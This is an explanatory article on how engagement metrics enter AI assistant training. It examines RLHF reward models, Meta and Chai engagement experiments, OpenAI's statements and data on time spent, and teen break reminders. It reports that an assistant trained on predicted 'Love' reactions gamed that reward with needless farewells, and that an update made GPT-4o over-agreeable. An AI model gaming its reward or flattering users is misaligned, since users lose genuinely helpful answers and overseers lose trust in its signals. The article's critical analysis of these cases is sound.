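# Task success, wellbeing and reflective endorsement as alternatives to engagement in training AI assistants

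## What is engagement, and how does it get into an assistant's training?

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Meta AI, is a program that answers people's requests using a large language model, a neural network that has learned to predict text. The companies that run assistants need a way to tell whether a new version is better than the old one. One way, familiar from search engines and social media, is to measure how long people stay, how many messages they send and how often they come back. These measures are called engagement metrics. They cost little to collect, are available within days and are relevant to revenue, but they don't measure whether people benefited from using the assistant.

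How much that omission matters depends on what a company does with the count, especially whether it affects training.

### From comparisons to a reward

Developers build an assistant in two stages, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, a network processes a large amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers, or weights, until it predicts the next word well. The resulting model can continue a text in almost any style but doesn't reliably answer questions. Post-training teaches it to do so. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of good answers, and then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, as Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Position*, raters compare candidate answers and mark the one they prefer, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely.

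Raters cannot compare every answer a model produces during training, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to stand in for them. It gives each reply a numerical score based on the conversation. Developers usually train it using the Bradley–Terry model, as *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) did for Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. If two replies have scores a and b, the probability that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)). Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a two-point lead gives about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices.

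During reinforcement learning, the assistant writes several replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty usually keeps the assistant close to its original behaviour, because a reward model is only reliable on text similar to its training data. A variant called best-of-N skips the weight update and saves that computation. The assistant drafts N replies, and the user sees only the one with the highest score.

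The number that this process increases is called the reward signal. It can come from raters, but it can also be a prediction of whether the user will send another message.

### What the common metrics count

| Metric | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Session length | Minutes, or turns of conversation, in one sitting | Whether the user stayed out of interest, difficulty or habit |
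| Messages sent | User messages per session, per day or per person | Whether a further message is a new request or a second attempt at a failed one |
| Daily, weekly or monthly active users | People who used the product at least once in the period | How much they used it, what for, and with what result |
| Retention | The share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month | Why they came back, and whether those who left had simply finished |

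Companies tend to see increases in these numbers as good news. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), on recommendations at Pinterest, treats more total time spent as a sign of deeper engagement and as supporting evidence of its quality. Meta's chat characters had two main measures. Nie and colleagues define engagement breadth as the average share of periods in a test week in which a user was active, and engagement depth as the average amount of use among people who used the product at all. Depth would go up if a new model drove away the lightest users, so it makes little sense to look at it without breadth.

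Retention is arguably the most meaningful measure of engagement, since people do abandon products that are useless to them. For some products, users may even need to return to benefit. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes how Ash, a mental-health assistant, was trained partly on the predicted probability that a user returns, alongside signals meant to protect the user's welfare. The argument is that a person has to come back to get better, and that heavier use of Ash is associated with greater improvement on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. But this association could also arise because people who are already improving keep using Ash.

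### A bug that raised revenue

The same change in an engagement count can come from a product getting better or getting worse. A well-known example comes from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Microsoft uses A/B tests, in which it splits users at random, shows one group the current version and the other a changed one, and compares the results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that a bug in one such test gave people very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10 per cent, and revenue per user by more than 30 per cent.

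Queries rose because people who did not find their answer searched again. Revenue rose because the advertisements were now more relevant compared with the worse ordinary results, so people clicked on them more. Bing's executives had query share and revenue per search among their top long-term goals, and a team that released whatever raised queries and revenue in a short test would have released the bug.

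Kohavi and colleagues took the query count apart to see what had gone wrong:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

where a session ends after 30 minutes without activity. The design of an A/B test fixes the number of users. Sessions per user ought to go up, on the view that satisfied people return more often, and this became a key component of Bing's criterion. Queries per session ought to go down, but only so long as people find what they came for, because a fall can also mean that they gave up. Ideally the team would have counted tasks, and it had no good way of identifying them.

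The number of messages is also an ambiguous signal for assistants. Someone who sends eight messages may be enjoying the conversation or may still be trying to get a spreadsheet formula that works. Bing's remedy of measuring return visits works less well for assistants. A return visit to a search engine is decent evidence of satisfaction because a dissatisfied searcher can easily go to a competitor. It is weaker evidence when people come to a chatbot for company, since they might return out of loneliness or habit.

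### Three uses of one number

A company can put a metric to three uses, and they differ in how hard they press on it.

A company can publish the number or set it as a business target. OpenAI aimed for one billion weekly active users by the end of 2025 and missed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports (1)* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. A target like that influences what staff work on, but no algorithm acts on it.

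A developer can use an engagement metric as a launch criterion, to decide whether a finished model reaches the public. Meta typically gave the new and current character models 10 per cent of traffic each and compared the breadth and depth of engagement over a week. Because the metric is used to select among a handful of candidates, its flaws do harm only if one of those candidates happens to score well because of them.

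Or it can use the number as a reward signal. Over thousands of updates, training will then reinforce whatever raises the number, including methods that nobody had in mind.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a proxy (something easy to measure that stands in for what one wants to know) tends to stop tracking its target once people optimise it. The "Love" reaction on Meta AI, a small heart that users attach to about one reply in a thousand, is a good example because Meta's researchers both proposed it as a test for releasing new versions and used it as a reward in training. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose the reaction as a proxy for user satisfaction and trained a model to predict it. Across ten versions of the assistant, none of them trained directly to win hearts, the predicted score correlated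 at 0.95 with the change in hearts that live users gave, so it looked like an excellent way to forecast hearts before a release.

Next they added the prediction to the reward, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. As they gave it more weight, the connection between a heart and a good reply weakened. At the higher of two weights, hearts rose by 28 per cent in a live test, but helpfulness scores fell by 16 per cent and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent. Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a chat, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The assistant began saying goodbye to people who were not leaving, in some conversations at every turn. At a third of that weight, hearts rose by 9.7 per cent, helpfulness scores fell by 4 per cent, and the researchers saw no repetitive farewells.

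Engagement can shape an assistant even when training rewards a different signal, if developers choose that signal because it tracks engagement. Han and colleagues rewarded hearts rather than retention, but they chose hearts partly because hearts were linked to retention: a share of hearts ten percentage points higher on a user's first day was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of being active in the second week. OpenAI may have seen something similar on a larger scale. In a December 2025 report that Low (2025) reposted, The Wall Street Journal described a marked rise in ChatGPT's daily active users after training came to rely on users' feedback.

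### The Chai experiment

Developers can also train a model directly for engagement. The clearest published example is *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, March 2023), from Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The researchers started with GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary conversation data made it dull.

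The researchers took their labels from users' behaviour instead of hiring raters. One scheme counted a reply as engaging if the user went on to send more messages, and another if the user didn't press the button for a new reply. A small reward model learned to predict the label from the conversation so far. In the app, the chatbot then drafted four replies and the user saw the one with the highest score. Only the reward model was trained on engagement. The chatbot's own weights didn't change, since the researchers left reinforcement learning for later, so this is a fairly mild form of pressure towards engagement.

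In the main test, separate groups of new users talked to the chatbot for thirty days. Each group's version used one of three reward models or none. The changes are relative to the group whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a fresh reply | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a fresh reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
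| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

All three reward models increased both conversation length and retention, but the one that produced the longest conversations had the smallest retention gain, and the one that barely lengthened them had a gain twice as large. The retention figures have a stated uncertainty of about 4.5 points either way. Session length and retention are both engagement metrics, yet the three models ranked differently on each. This fits poorly with the abstract, where Irvine and colleagues write that an increase of up to 70 per cent in conversation length "translates to" a retention gain of more than 30 per cent. In the thirty-day test, the 30 per cent gain came with conversations that were only 17 per cent longer.

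The experiment has other weaknesses. All the results are relative, so a 30 per cent improvement could mean a rise from 10 to 13 per cent of users or from 2 to 2.6. The paper is clearly a draft, with "X%" in place of some figures. Nobody measured users' wellbeing, so the extra retention could reflect better entertainment or compulsion. The experiment also used an entertainment app and a model that is tiny by present standards. It is too dated to be good evidence about today's assistants, but it does show that logs of user behaviour are enough to build a working engagement reward.

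Meta has since gone much further. Nie and colleagues, whose stated goal was to raise engagement breadth and depth, took fifteen versions of the character model through the full sequence of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024 raised engagement. The exception was version 12. A reward model rated its replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7 per cent of the time on user traffic, compared with 50 to 65 per cent for successful versions, but breadth was flat and depth fell by 2.9 per cent. The team now treats a rate above 65 per cent as a warning.

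Its main reward was raters' judgement of which reply was more engaging. The team also built predictors of user behaviour, including whether the user would continue within ten minutes, but found them "unsuitable for direct optimization in online RL" because a model could game them too easily. It kept two of them for choosing training examples. The decision not to use predicted behaviour as a direct reward was an engineering one, aimed at increasing engagement, and users' welfare played no part in it.

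Anderson and colleagues argue that business incentives also encourage engagement, because usage-based pricing and retention targets reward continued interaction even when less of it would be better for the user. Critics and some developers have proposed three other standards. Task success means that the user accomplished what they came to do, which OpenAI said in August 2025 it cared about more than time spent. Wellbeing means how well the user's life is going over weeks or longer, as measured by validated questionnaires or life outcomes. Reflective endorsement means that the user, looking back with more information, judges that the assistant's influence was good.

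## What did OpenAI say it would measure instead of time spent, and what has it done since?

OpenAI's blog post *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025) contains the company's clearest public statement against engagement as a goal. OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent and clicks than about task success, or "whether you leave the product having done what you came for". It kept one engagement metric, retention, and tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it says shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

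OpenAI gave two reasons why its interests match its users'. First, it said that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. Its new agent, for example, could book a doctor's appointment or summarise an inbox without the user opening the app. Second, it said that people whom ChatGPT helps will want it to do more for them and will subscribe "for the long haul".

"We care more" is a comparison, so OpenAI could honour it while still tracking time spent and acting on it. OpenAI didn't define a metric for whether users had done what they came for, give any figures, or say over what period it would judge success. Nor did it say whether the measure would decide which models it releases or play a part in their training. One of its examples is a user preparing for a difficult conversation with a boss. ChatGPT might offer a practice scenario, and the user might leave feeling confident,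 but OpenAI normally has no record of how the later conversation with the boss went.

The only thing OpenAI calls a test in the post is whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they love turned to ChatGPT for support. Some press coverage gave a different test. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it doesn't want ChatGPT to become a social media time sink* says OpenAI asks whether people return and feel they are making progress. OpenAI didn't write that, and the difference matters because people can feel they are making progress when they aren't.

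OpenAI announced reminders to take breaks and also said it was improving how it measures "real-world usefulness over the long term". Earlier that spring, it had withdrawn an update that had made GPT-4o too agreeable.

### Do subscriptions align OpenAI with its users?

The subscription argument is that people who get real help from ChatGPT will pay for it, so OpenAI makes more money by helping people. But even if everyone ChatGPT helps subscribed, other people might pay because they enjoy the flattery, feel attached to the chatbot's personality or forgot to cancel. The incentive would favour usefulness alone only if these other reasons were rare or hard for a company to encourage.

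OpenAI could have made a better version of the argument by pointing out that a flat monthly fee gives it a reason not to want people's time for its own sake. Every answer uses computing power that the company pays for, so a subscriber who gets a working spreadsheet formula in five minutes is cheaper to serve than one who needs an hour, and both pay the same fee. A social network that lives on advertising has the opposite incentive, because each extra minute gives it more room for advertisements.

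A subscription business still has to care about retention, because it needs people to renew, and it earns the same from a renewal whatever the motive behind it. OpenAI appears to be under this pressure. In April 2026, Bloomberg relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the rate at which subscribers leave remained a challenge for the company.

### When does a return visit show usefulness?

Retention metrics count every returning user, whatever the reason for the visit. A return visit is good evidence of usefulness when the need for it arises outside the product. A programmer who brings a new bug to ChatGPT each morning can tell whether yesterday's fix worked, and could switch to Claude or Gemini if it didn't. But someone who talks to ChatGPT every evening out of loneliness may see friends less often as a result, and so have more reason to return.

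OpenAI's post treats daily, weekly and monthly return as the same kind of evidence, but how often people return also matters. Few people have laboratory results to interpret every day, and for many useful tasks we would expect a visit once a month or less. A company that tries to turn monthly users into daily ones has to find uses that recur daily, which include coding and study but also companionship.

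There is also direct evidence that users can return more often for a bad reason. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), cites four OpenAI employees who said that users in the A/B test of the over-agreeable GPT-4o update were more likely to come back daily. It also describes a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have contributed to those outcomes, or distressed people may turn to ChatGPT more.

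"Less time" is ambiguous, like a fall in Bing's queries per session, because people may have finished sooner or given up. OpenAI can't learn much from return visits or short sessions without separately measuring whether the task succeeded. If a new version of ChatGPT raised both retention and task success, people would probably be returning because it helped. If only retention rose, OpenAI would have reason to check whether flattery or habit was bringing people back.

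### The October 2025 figures on emotional reliance

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, estimates how many people show signs of returning to ChatGPT in an unhealthy way. It covers psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on AI. For each area, OpenAI wrote a detailed guide, which it calls a taxonomy, describing these conversations and how the model should and shouldn't respond. The guide to emotional reliance separates healthy engagement from worrying use, such as when someone seems attached only to ChatGPT and neglects other people, their own welfare or their duties.

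By this standard, about 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week and 0.03 per cent of messages show potentially heightened emotional attachment to it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put weekly users at 800 million, so 0.15 per cent would be about 1.2 million people.

OpenAI also reported how a recent update to GPT-5 had changed the model's replies in such conversations.

| How OpenAI tested the replies | Compared with | Result for emotional reliance |
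|---|---|---|
| Estimate from recent real conversations | GPT-5 as released on 15 August | About 80% fewer replies that fell short of the guide |
| Clinicians' ratings on difficult conversations (n = 507) | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired replies |
| Automated grading on more than 1,000 difficult conversations | The previous GPT-5 | 97% of replies complied, up from 50% |

These results describe what the assistant writes and don't show that fewer people became attached to it. OpenAI gave no earlier count of attached users to compare with the 0.15 per cent. The figure also doesn't show how other users are doing, since someone with no sign of exclusive attachment may be getting a lot out of ChatGPT or wasting an hour a day on it.

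OpenAI acknowledged that the estimates are fragile too. These conversations are so rare that a small change in method can greatly change the count. Suppose that 150 people in 100,000 are truly attached, and that an automated detector finds 135 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It will flag about 235 people. If it wrongly flags two in a thousand, it will flag about 335, although nobody's behaviour has changed. Clinicians also don't fully agree on what a good reply looks like. Across the areas that OpenAI studied, clinicians rating the same reply agreed between 71 and 77 per cent of the time.

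OpenAI promised to add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. This brings the measure close to being a launch criterion, although the company didn't state what result would stop a release. It also wrote that it uses the guides in post-training to teach the model, for example, to encourage users to spend time with other people. So training already makes limited use of a standard with some connection to wellbeing. This is possible because a grader can check a reply against a written guide without waiting to see how the user's life goes. OpenAI didn't explain whether those grades are a reward signal or only help select examples for the model to imitate.

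### What reporters found about growth targets

In the same month, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI set a target for daily use. They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told them that OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the product each hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues didn't see why this mattered. By April 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries write, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

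The account of the October target relies on four anonymous employees with access to OpenAI's internal messages. They described an announcement in which Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and wrote that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The announcement linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

A target like this can conflict with users' interests, but it doesn't have to. Daily use depends on two things:

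average daily users = weekly users × average days of use per week ÷ 7

If 800 million weekly users each used ChatGPT on an average of 3.5 days a week, it would have 400 million users on an average day. Raising that by 5 per cent would take either 40 million more weekly users or an average of about 3.7 days per user. Recruiting new users is ordinary growth, but getting existing users to come more often is good for them only if ChatGPT has more to offer them. The reported goal did not distinguish between new users and more frequent use.

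OpenAI told the Times that it aims for "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company was building ChatGPT to help users thrive and reach their goals, and repeated its August claim that users returning to ChatGPT shows it is useful. The October guide partly clarifies what "healthy engagement" means in extreme cases, where a user neglects other people for the chatbot, but offers much less guidance on milder habits that do the user no good.

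OpenAI's own publications confirm that it considers usage when deciding on a release. *Expanding on sycophancy*, its account of the GPT-4o rollback, lists "usage patterns" among the results the company looks at when it tries a new model on a small number of users, along with thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences.

A more serious claim is that OpenAI has used engagement in training. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads* cites a report by The Information that engagement metrics were taking precedence in post-training, that the goal was to have people log in every day, and that some staff objected. If this is right, OpenAI was already using engagement to shape its models as well as to choose between them. But the claim is third-hand, with no detail on which metric OpenAI used or how. The Decoder cites, as a visible sign, ChatGPT's habit of ending answers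 by suggesting several next steps. ChatGPT could just as well do this because raters found such suggestions helpful.

### The "code red" memo

In early December 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sent staff a memo declaring a "code red" over ChatGPT. AP's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declares ‘code red’ to improve ChatGPT* (2025), citing The Wall Street Journal, lists speed, reliability and personalisation as the features that needed work. People familiar with the memo confirmed it to Bloomberg, whose *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) adds that OpenAI would delay work on advertising and autonomous agents.

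A week later, the Journal's longer account, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), described Altman putting ChatGPT's mass popularity ahead of more ambitious research. Side projects such as the Sora video generator were to pause for eight weeks. The important detail about what OpenAI optimises is that Altman wanted "better use of user signals", which Tangermann quotes from the Journal in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*. Altman also wrote that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings such as LM Arena, a public leaderboard on which people see two models' answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer.

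Tangermann takes this to mean that OpenAI would pursue engagement even if its models became more sycophantic, which goes further than the quoted words. "User signals" could include signs of failure, such as a user making the same request three times. Still, LM Arena ranks models by which of two answers users prefer, and only four months earlier OpenAI had said that it wanted to measure more than whether people liked an answer in the moment. The memo is compatible with the rejection of time spent, since these preferences don't measure time, but it fits less well with the promise about long-term usefulness.

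Altman was still reporting growth to staff in early 2026. He told them that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10 per cent a month, according to a CNBC report relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week*.

### Advertising and time spent

In August 2025 OpenAI had argued that its interests aligned with users' because it sold subscriptions. On 16 January 2026 it announced that it would test advertisements in the United States on the free version of ChatGPT and on Go, a subscription costing $8 a month. More expensive plans would remain ad-free. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) includes the sentence "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" among its principles, followed by a commitment to put users' trust and experience above revenue.

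This principle is firmer than the August wording. On an ordinary reading, it rules out rewarding time spent when training models and choosing models because they lengthen sessions. But it covers only time, so OpenAI could follow it exactly and still try to increase return visits, messages or daily active users, which are the measures discussed in reporting on its growth targets.

Advertising also weakens the flat-fee argument for users who see advertisements. OpenAI planned to put them at the bottom of answers, so more answers mean more advertising space to sell. Two features limit this incentive. First, OpenAI excluded sensitive subjects, including health and mental health, from the test, so it shouldn't earn advertising money directly from many of the conversations in which emotional reliance is a concern. Second, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that advertisers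 in most campaigns now bid for clicks or other outcomes, so someone who asks one question about business software may earn OpenAI more than someone who chats all evening.

The test began on 9 February. In a March update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and low rates of users dismissing ads, and took these results as support for expanding to other countries. By 31 August, advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, and OpenAI described its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience as "strong". It didn't publish values for these measures or explain what they count. OpenAI evidently has some internal measure of how users regard ChatGPT and relies on it for business decisions, but nobody outside the company can judge whether it would detect a problem.

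The section on long-term value in the February post doesn't repeat the sentence about time spent. That is weak evidence of a retreat, because the post refers readers to the January principles and OpenAI cited them again in August. A larger problem is that outsiders can't check whether OpenAI follows the principle. NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model*, which criticises the advertising plan, proposes that regulators require independent audits of AI advertising systems and a strict separation between the teams that optimise advertisements and those that align the models. Such an audit would help outsiders check the January principle if it also covered the rewards used in post-training.

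### Has OpenAI published a measure of usefulness?

OpenAI appears not to have published the share of users who leave having done what they came for, or any measure of whether ChatGPT is still useful to people months later. It has published much other data, some of which could be mistaken for such a measure.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (27 February 2026) announces a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact, who may receive a notification when the user seems to need support. It also describes new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, where OpenAI had previously admitted its safeguards could weaken. Much of the rest concerns lawsuits over ChatGPT's effects on users' mental health. OpenAI gave no new estimate of emotional reliance and no figure for wellbeing.

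OpenAI Signals, a series of public reports and datasets on how people use ChatGPT, would be a natural place to publish a task-success rate. The report that introduced the series in February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026) covers adoption over time, regional differences, and use at and outside work. It sorts messages into "asking" for information or advice, "doing", where the user wants ChatGPT to perform a task, and "expressing", which is neither. The "doing" category records what users request but not whether ChatGPT succeeds. A request for a spreadsheet formula adds one message to the category whether or not the formula works, and a user who has to ask three times adds three.

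Later updates continue in the same way. OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* describes a broader mix of users and increasingly recurring tasks, which it takes as a sign of more embedded use. *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, which covers the second quarter, finds that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for tasks such as editing, coding and analysis at work as outside work. By autumn, OpenAI's public charts covered messages from September 2026 and still used the three categories.

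OpenAI's researchers came closest to measuring success in September 2025, in a large analysis of ChatGPT conversations. An automated classifier used the user's next message to judge whether each exchange had gone well. eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) reports that by mid-2025, exchanges judged good were more than four times as common as those judged bad. The ratio was about seven to one for self-expression and about two to one for technical help.

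This measures satisfaction, which is an odd choice for OpenAI's purpose. The classifier needs a next message to judge, and a user who gets what they came for and closes the app, which OpenAI described as success, doesn't send one. The gap between subjects may also be a poor guide to where ChatGPT is most useful, because users find out when code fails and complain, but they have no equivalent test for a conversation about feelings.

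Even people find this judgement hard. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a newsletter critique, reports that the researchers validated their classifiers on 149 conversations, and that human raters' agreement on interaction quality had a kappa of 0.13. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. At 0.13, two people reading the same exchange would agree on whether the user was satisfied only slightly more than chance would predict, and agreeing on whether the task was done would be harder.

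## Do break reminders change how people use an assistant?

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a task-success rate, but it has published how teenagers react to break reminders, which are messages that appear during a long session and suggest stopping. These reminders are OpenAI's most visible response to long sessions since its August 2025 statement, and some lawmakers now require similar messages from chatbots that people use for companionship.

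### What the reminders look like

The reminder that OpenAI introduced in August 2025 is a pop-up headed "Just checking in", with the question "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" and two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Users have to click or tap through it to continue, much like the reminders in some Nintendo games, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT will now remind you to take breaks, following mental health concerns*. Shibu (2025), in *Is Your ChatGPT Session Going On Too Long?*, noted that OpenAI hadn't announced how often the pop-up would appear.

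Neither button on OpenAI's reminder is labelled as a way to stop. Continuing takes one click, while a user who wants a break has to close the app or walk away. "This was helpful" could refer to the reminder or the conversation, so OpenAI would learn little from counting the clicks. A pop-up designed to shorten sessions might offer to save the conversation and close it. OpenAI's stated aim was to keep adjusting the reminders so that they "feel natural and helpful", which concerns how users receive them rather than how long they stay.

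In July, OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) announced more frequent break reminders for teenagers. In August, the company included reminders in ChatGPT for Teens, a set of default protections for users who say they are under 18 or whom OpenAI's software estimates to be. The reminder appears after 90 minutes of use within a three-hour period, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections*, so a teenager who chats for 50 minutes, eats dinner for 20 and chats for another 40 will see one. Some reminders also tell teenagers that they are interacting with AI, as Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports. Families can also set Quiet Hours, during which ChatGPT is unavailable.

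The stricter version may miss teenagers who lie about their age. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, found that test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even after testers wrote that they were 13.

### Reminders leave the model as it was

A break reminder is a feature of the interface and doesn't alter the model's weights, the reward signal used in training or the launch criteria for the next model. A company could train a model to prolong conversations and still show break reminders in the same app.

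The reminder and the model would then work against each other, and the model would have far more opportunities to influence the user. If training had taught the model to end each reply with a question that invites another message, a teenager who sends a message every two minutes would see about 45 of these questions before the 90-minute reminder.

The teenage version does change some of what ChatGPT writes. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) refers to an updated specification for its models' behavior with minors, under which ChatGPT shouldn't encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Such rules apply to every reply, so they could have more effect than a reminder if the model followed them. But the Youth AI Safety Institute ran the same tests before and after the launch and found that ChatGPT still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it like a person.

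OpenAI could test fairly easily whether reminders work, because it can show a pop-up to some users and not to others without training a second model.

### The October 2026 figures

OpenAI gave its first report on teenage use on 7 October 2026, the day that Common Sense Media published its assessment. The report appeared with a new college-planning tool in OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. The Indian Express relays three figures that bear on long sessions:

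- Teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average.
- Fewer than 2 per cent of them chat for more than three hours without a break.
- In nearly half of the teenage conversations in which a reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes.

The first figure is reassuring about the typical teenager but is weak evidence about the heaviest users, whom reminders are for. If 2 per cent of teenage users spent three hours a day on ChatGPT, they would add only 3.6 minutes to the overall average, which could still be 15 minutes provided the rest averaged just under 12. That 2 per cent would be 20,000 people for every million teenage users.

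OpenAI also compared the 15 minutes with the roughly five hours a day that teenagers spend on social media, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI pubblica dati positivi su ChatGPT for Teens*. This measures one product against a whole category. It would be fairer to compare ChatGPT with a single social media app, or all chatbots with all social media.

Among teenagers whose sessions had lasted more than three hours, over 80 per cent had made at least one request related to learning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026). This figure is compatible with long sessions devoted almost entirely to schoolwork and with long sessions that have hardly anything to do with it. For example, a teenager who sends a message every three minutes sends 60 in three hours. If each message had only a 3 per cent chance of being about learning,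 independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.97^60, or about 84 per cent.

### How many would have stopped anyway?

The Indian Express describes the figure on reminders as an attempt to show that OpenAI's measures were working. But some of the conversations in which a reminder appeared would have ended within five minutes without it, and we need to know how many to measure the reminder's effect.

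A simple model gives a sense of the possible size. Suppose that users who reach the reminder have, on average, eight minutes of conversation left, and that they are equally likely to stop in any given minute. The chance that a user is still chatting after t minutes is then e^(−t/8), and the chance that the user has stopped within five minutes is

1 − e^(−5/8) ≈ 0.46

About 46 per cent would end within five minutes with no reminder at all, which is hard to distinguish from "nearly half". The answer depends heavily on the assumed eight minutes:

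| Average time left without a reminder | Share who would stop within five minutes anyway |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 63% |
| 8 minutes | 46% |
| 15 minutes | 28% |
| 30 minutes | 15% |

If such sessions lasted another 30 minutes on average, the reminder would account for roughly 30 percentage points, a large effect. If they lasted another five minutes, users who saw the reminder would have been less likely to stop than we'd expect without one. OpenAI didn't publish how much longer such sessions usually last, so its figure is consistent with either case.

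People who have already chatted for 90 minutes may well have more than eight minutes left, which would favour the reminder if OpenAI had counted only users who stopped. But it also counted users who took a break, and people pause for many reasons during a long session. Suppose a user has 30 minutes left on average but also pauses about once every ten minutes, to work through a problem on paper or answer a text. The combined rate of stopping and pausing is 1/30 + 1/10 per minute, so the chance of doing one or the other within five minutes is about 49 per cent. The number of breaks therefore depends on how long a silence has to last to count as one, and none of the press reports gives that length.

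The figure also doesn't show whether users soon came back. A teenager who closes ChatGPT four minutes after a reminder and reopens it ten minutes later still counts as a success. Because the figure is a share of conversations, a teenager who sees a reminder every evening is counted many more times than one who sees a single reminder.

### A test that would settle it

OpenAI could answer the question with a randomised trial, showing reminders to one group of teenagers and not to another. For the second group, it would record when a reminder would have appeared. If 49 per cent of the first group stopped or paused within five minutes of a reminder, and 46 per cent of the second did so within five minutes of the recorded time, the reminders would have raised the share by about three percentage points. Most of the teenagers who stopped or paused after a reminder would have done so anyway.

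The trial should randomise users rather than conversations, since someone who saw a reminder on Monday may behave differently on Tuesday. It should also compare total minutes of use over the following days and late-night use, to show whether the reminder reduced use or only moved it.

The trial wouldn't have to be large. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

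where p is the share expected to stop and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives an 80 per cent chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5 per cent level of significance. With p at 0.46 and d at 0.03, each group needs about 4,400 people. Mint's *Is ChatGPT safe for teens?* reports that almost 1.2 million teenagers used a single learning feature in one week, so even if only one in a hundred of those reached the 90-minute mark, OpenAI would have enough.

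Withholding a protection from minors raises an ethical objection, and in some places the law may forbid it. OpenAI could instead vary when the reminder appears. If one group saw it after 90 minutes and the other after 120, the second group's behaviour between those points would show what happens without a reminder, and everyone would still get one.

OpenAI made roughly this kind of comparison for a different claim. Mint reports that teenagers with access to the teenage version sent on average 2.7 million more learning-related messages than teenagers still waiting for it. That number must be a difference between group totals, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how large the groups were or whether OpenAI assigned teenagers to them at random. But OpenAI evidently had users with and without the new version at the same time and thought the comparison worth publishing. It gave no such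 comparison for reminders. Comparing the same two groups might not have isolated the effect of reminders, because OpenAI had announced more frequent reminders for teenagers a month before the teenage version came out.

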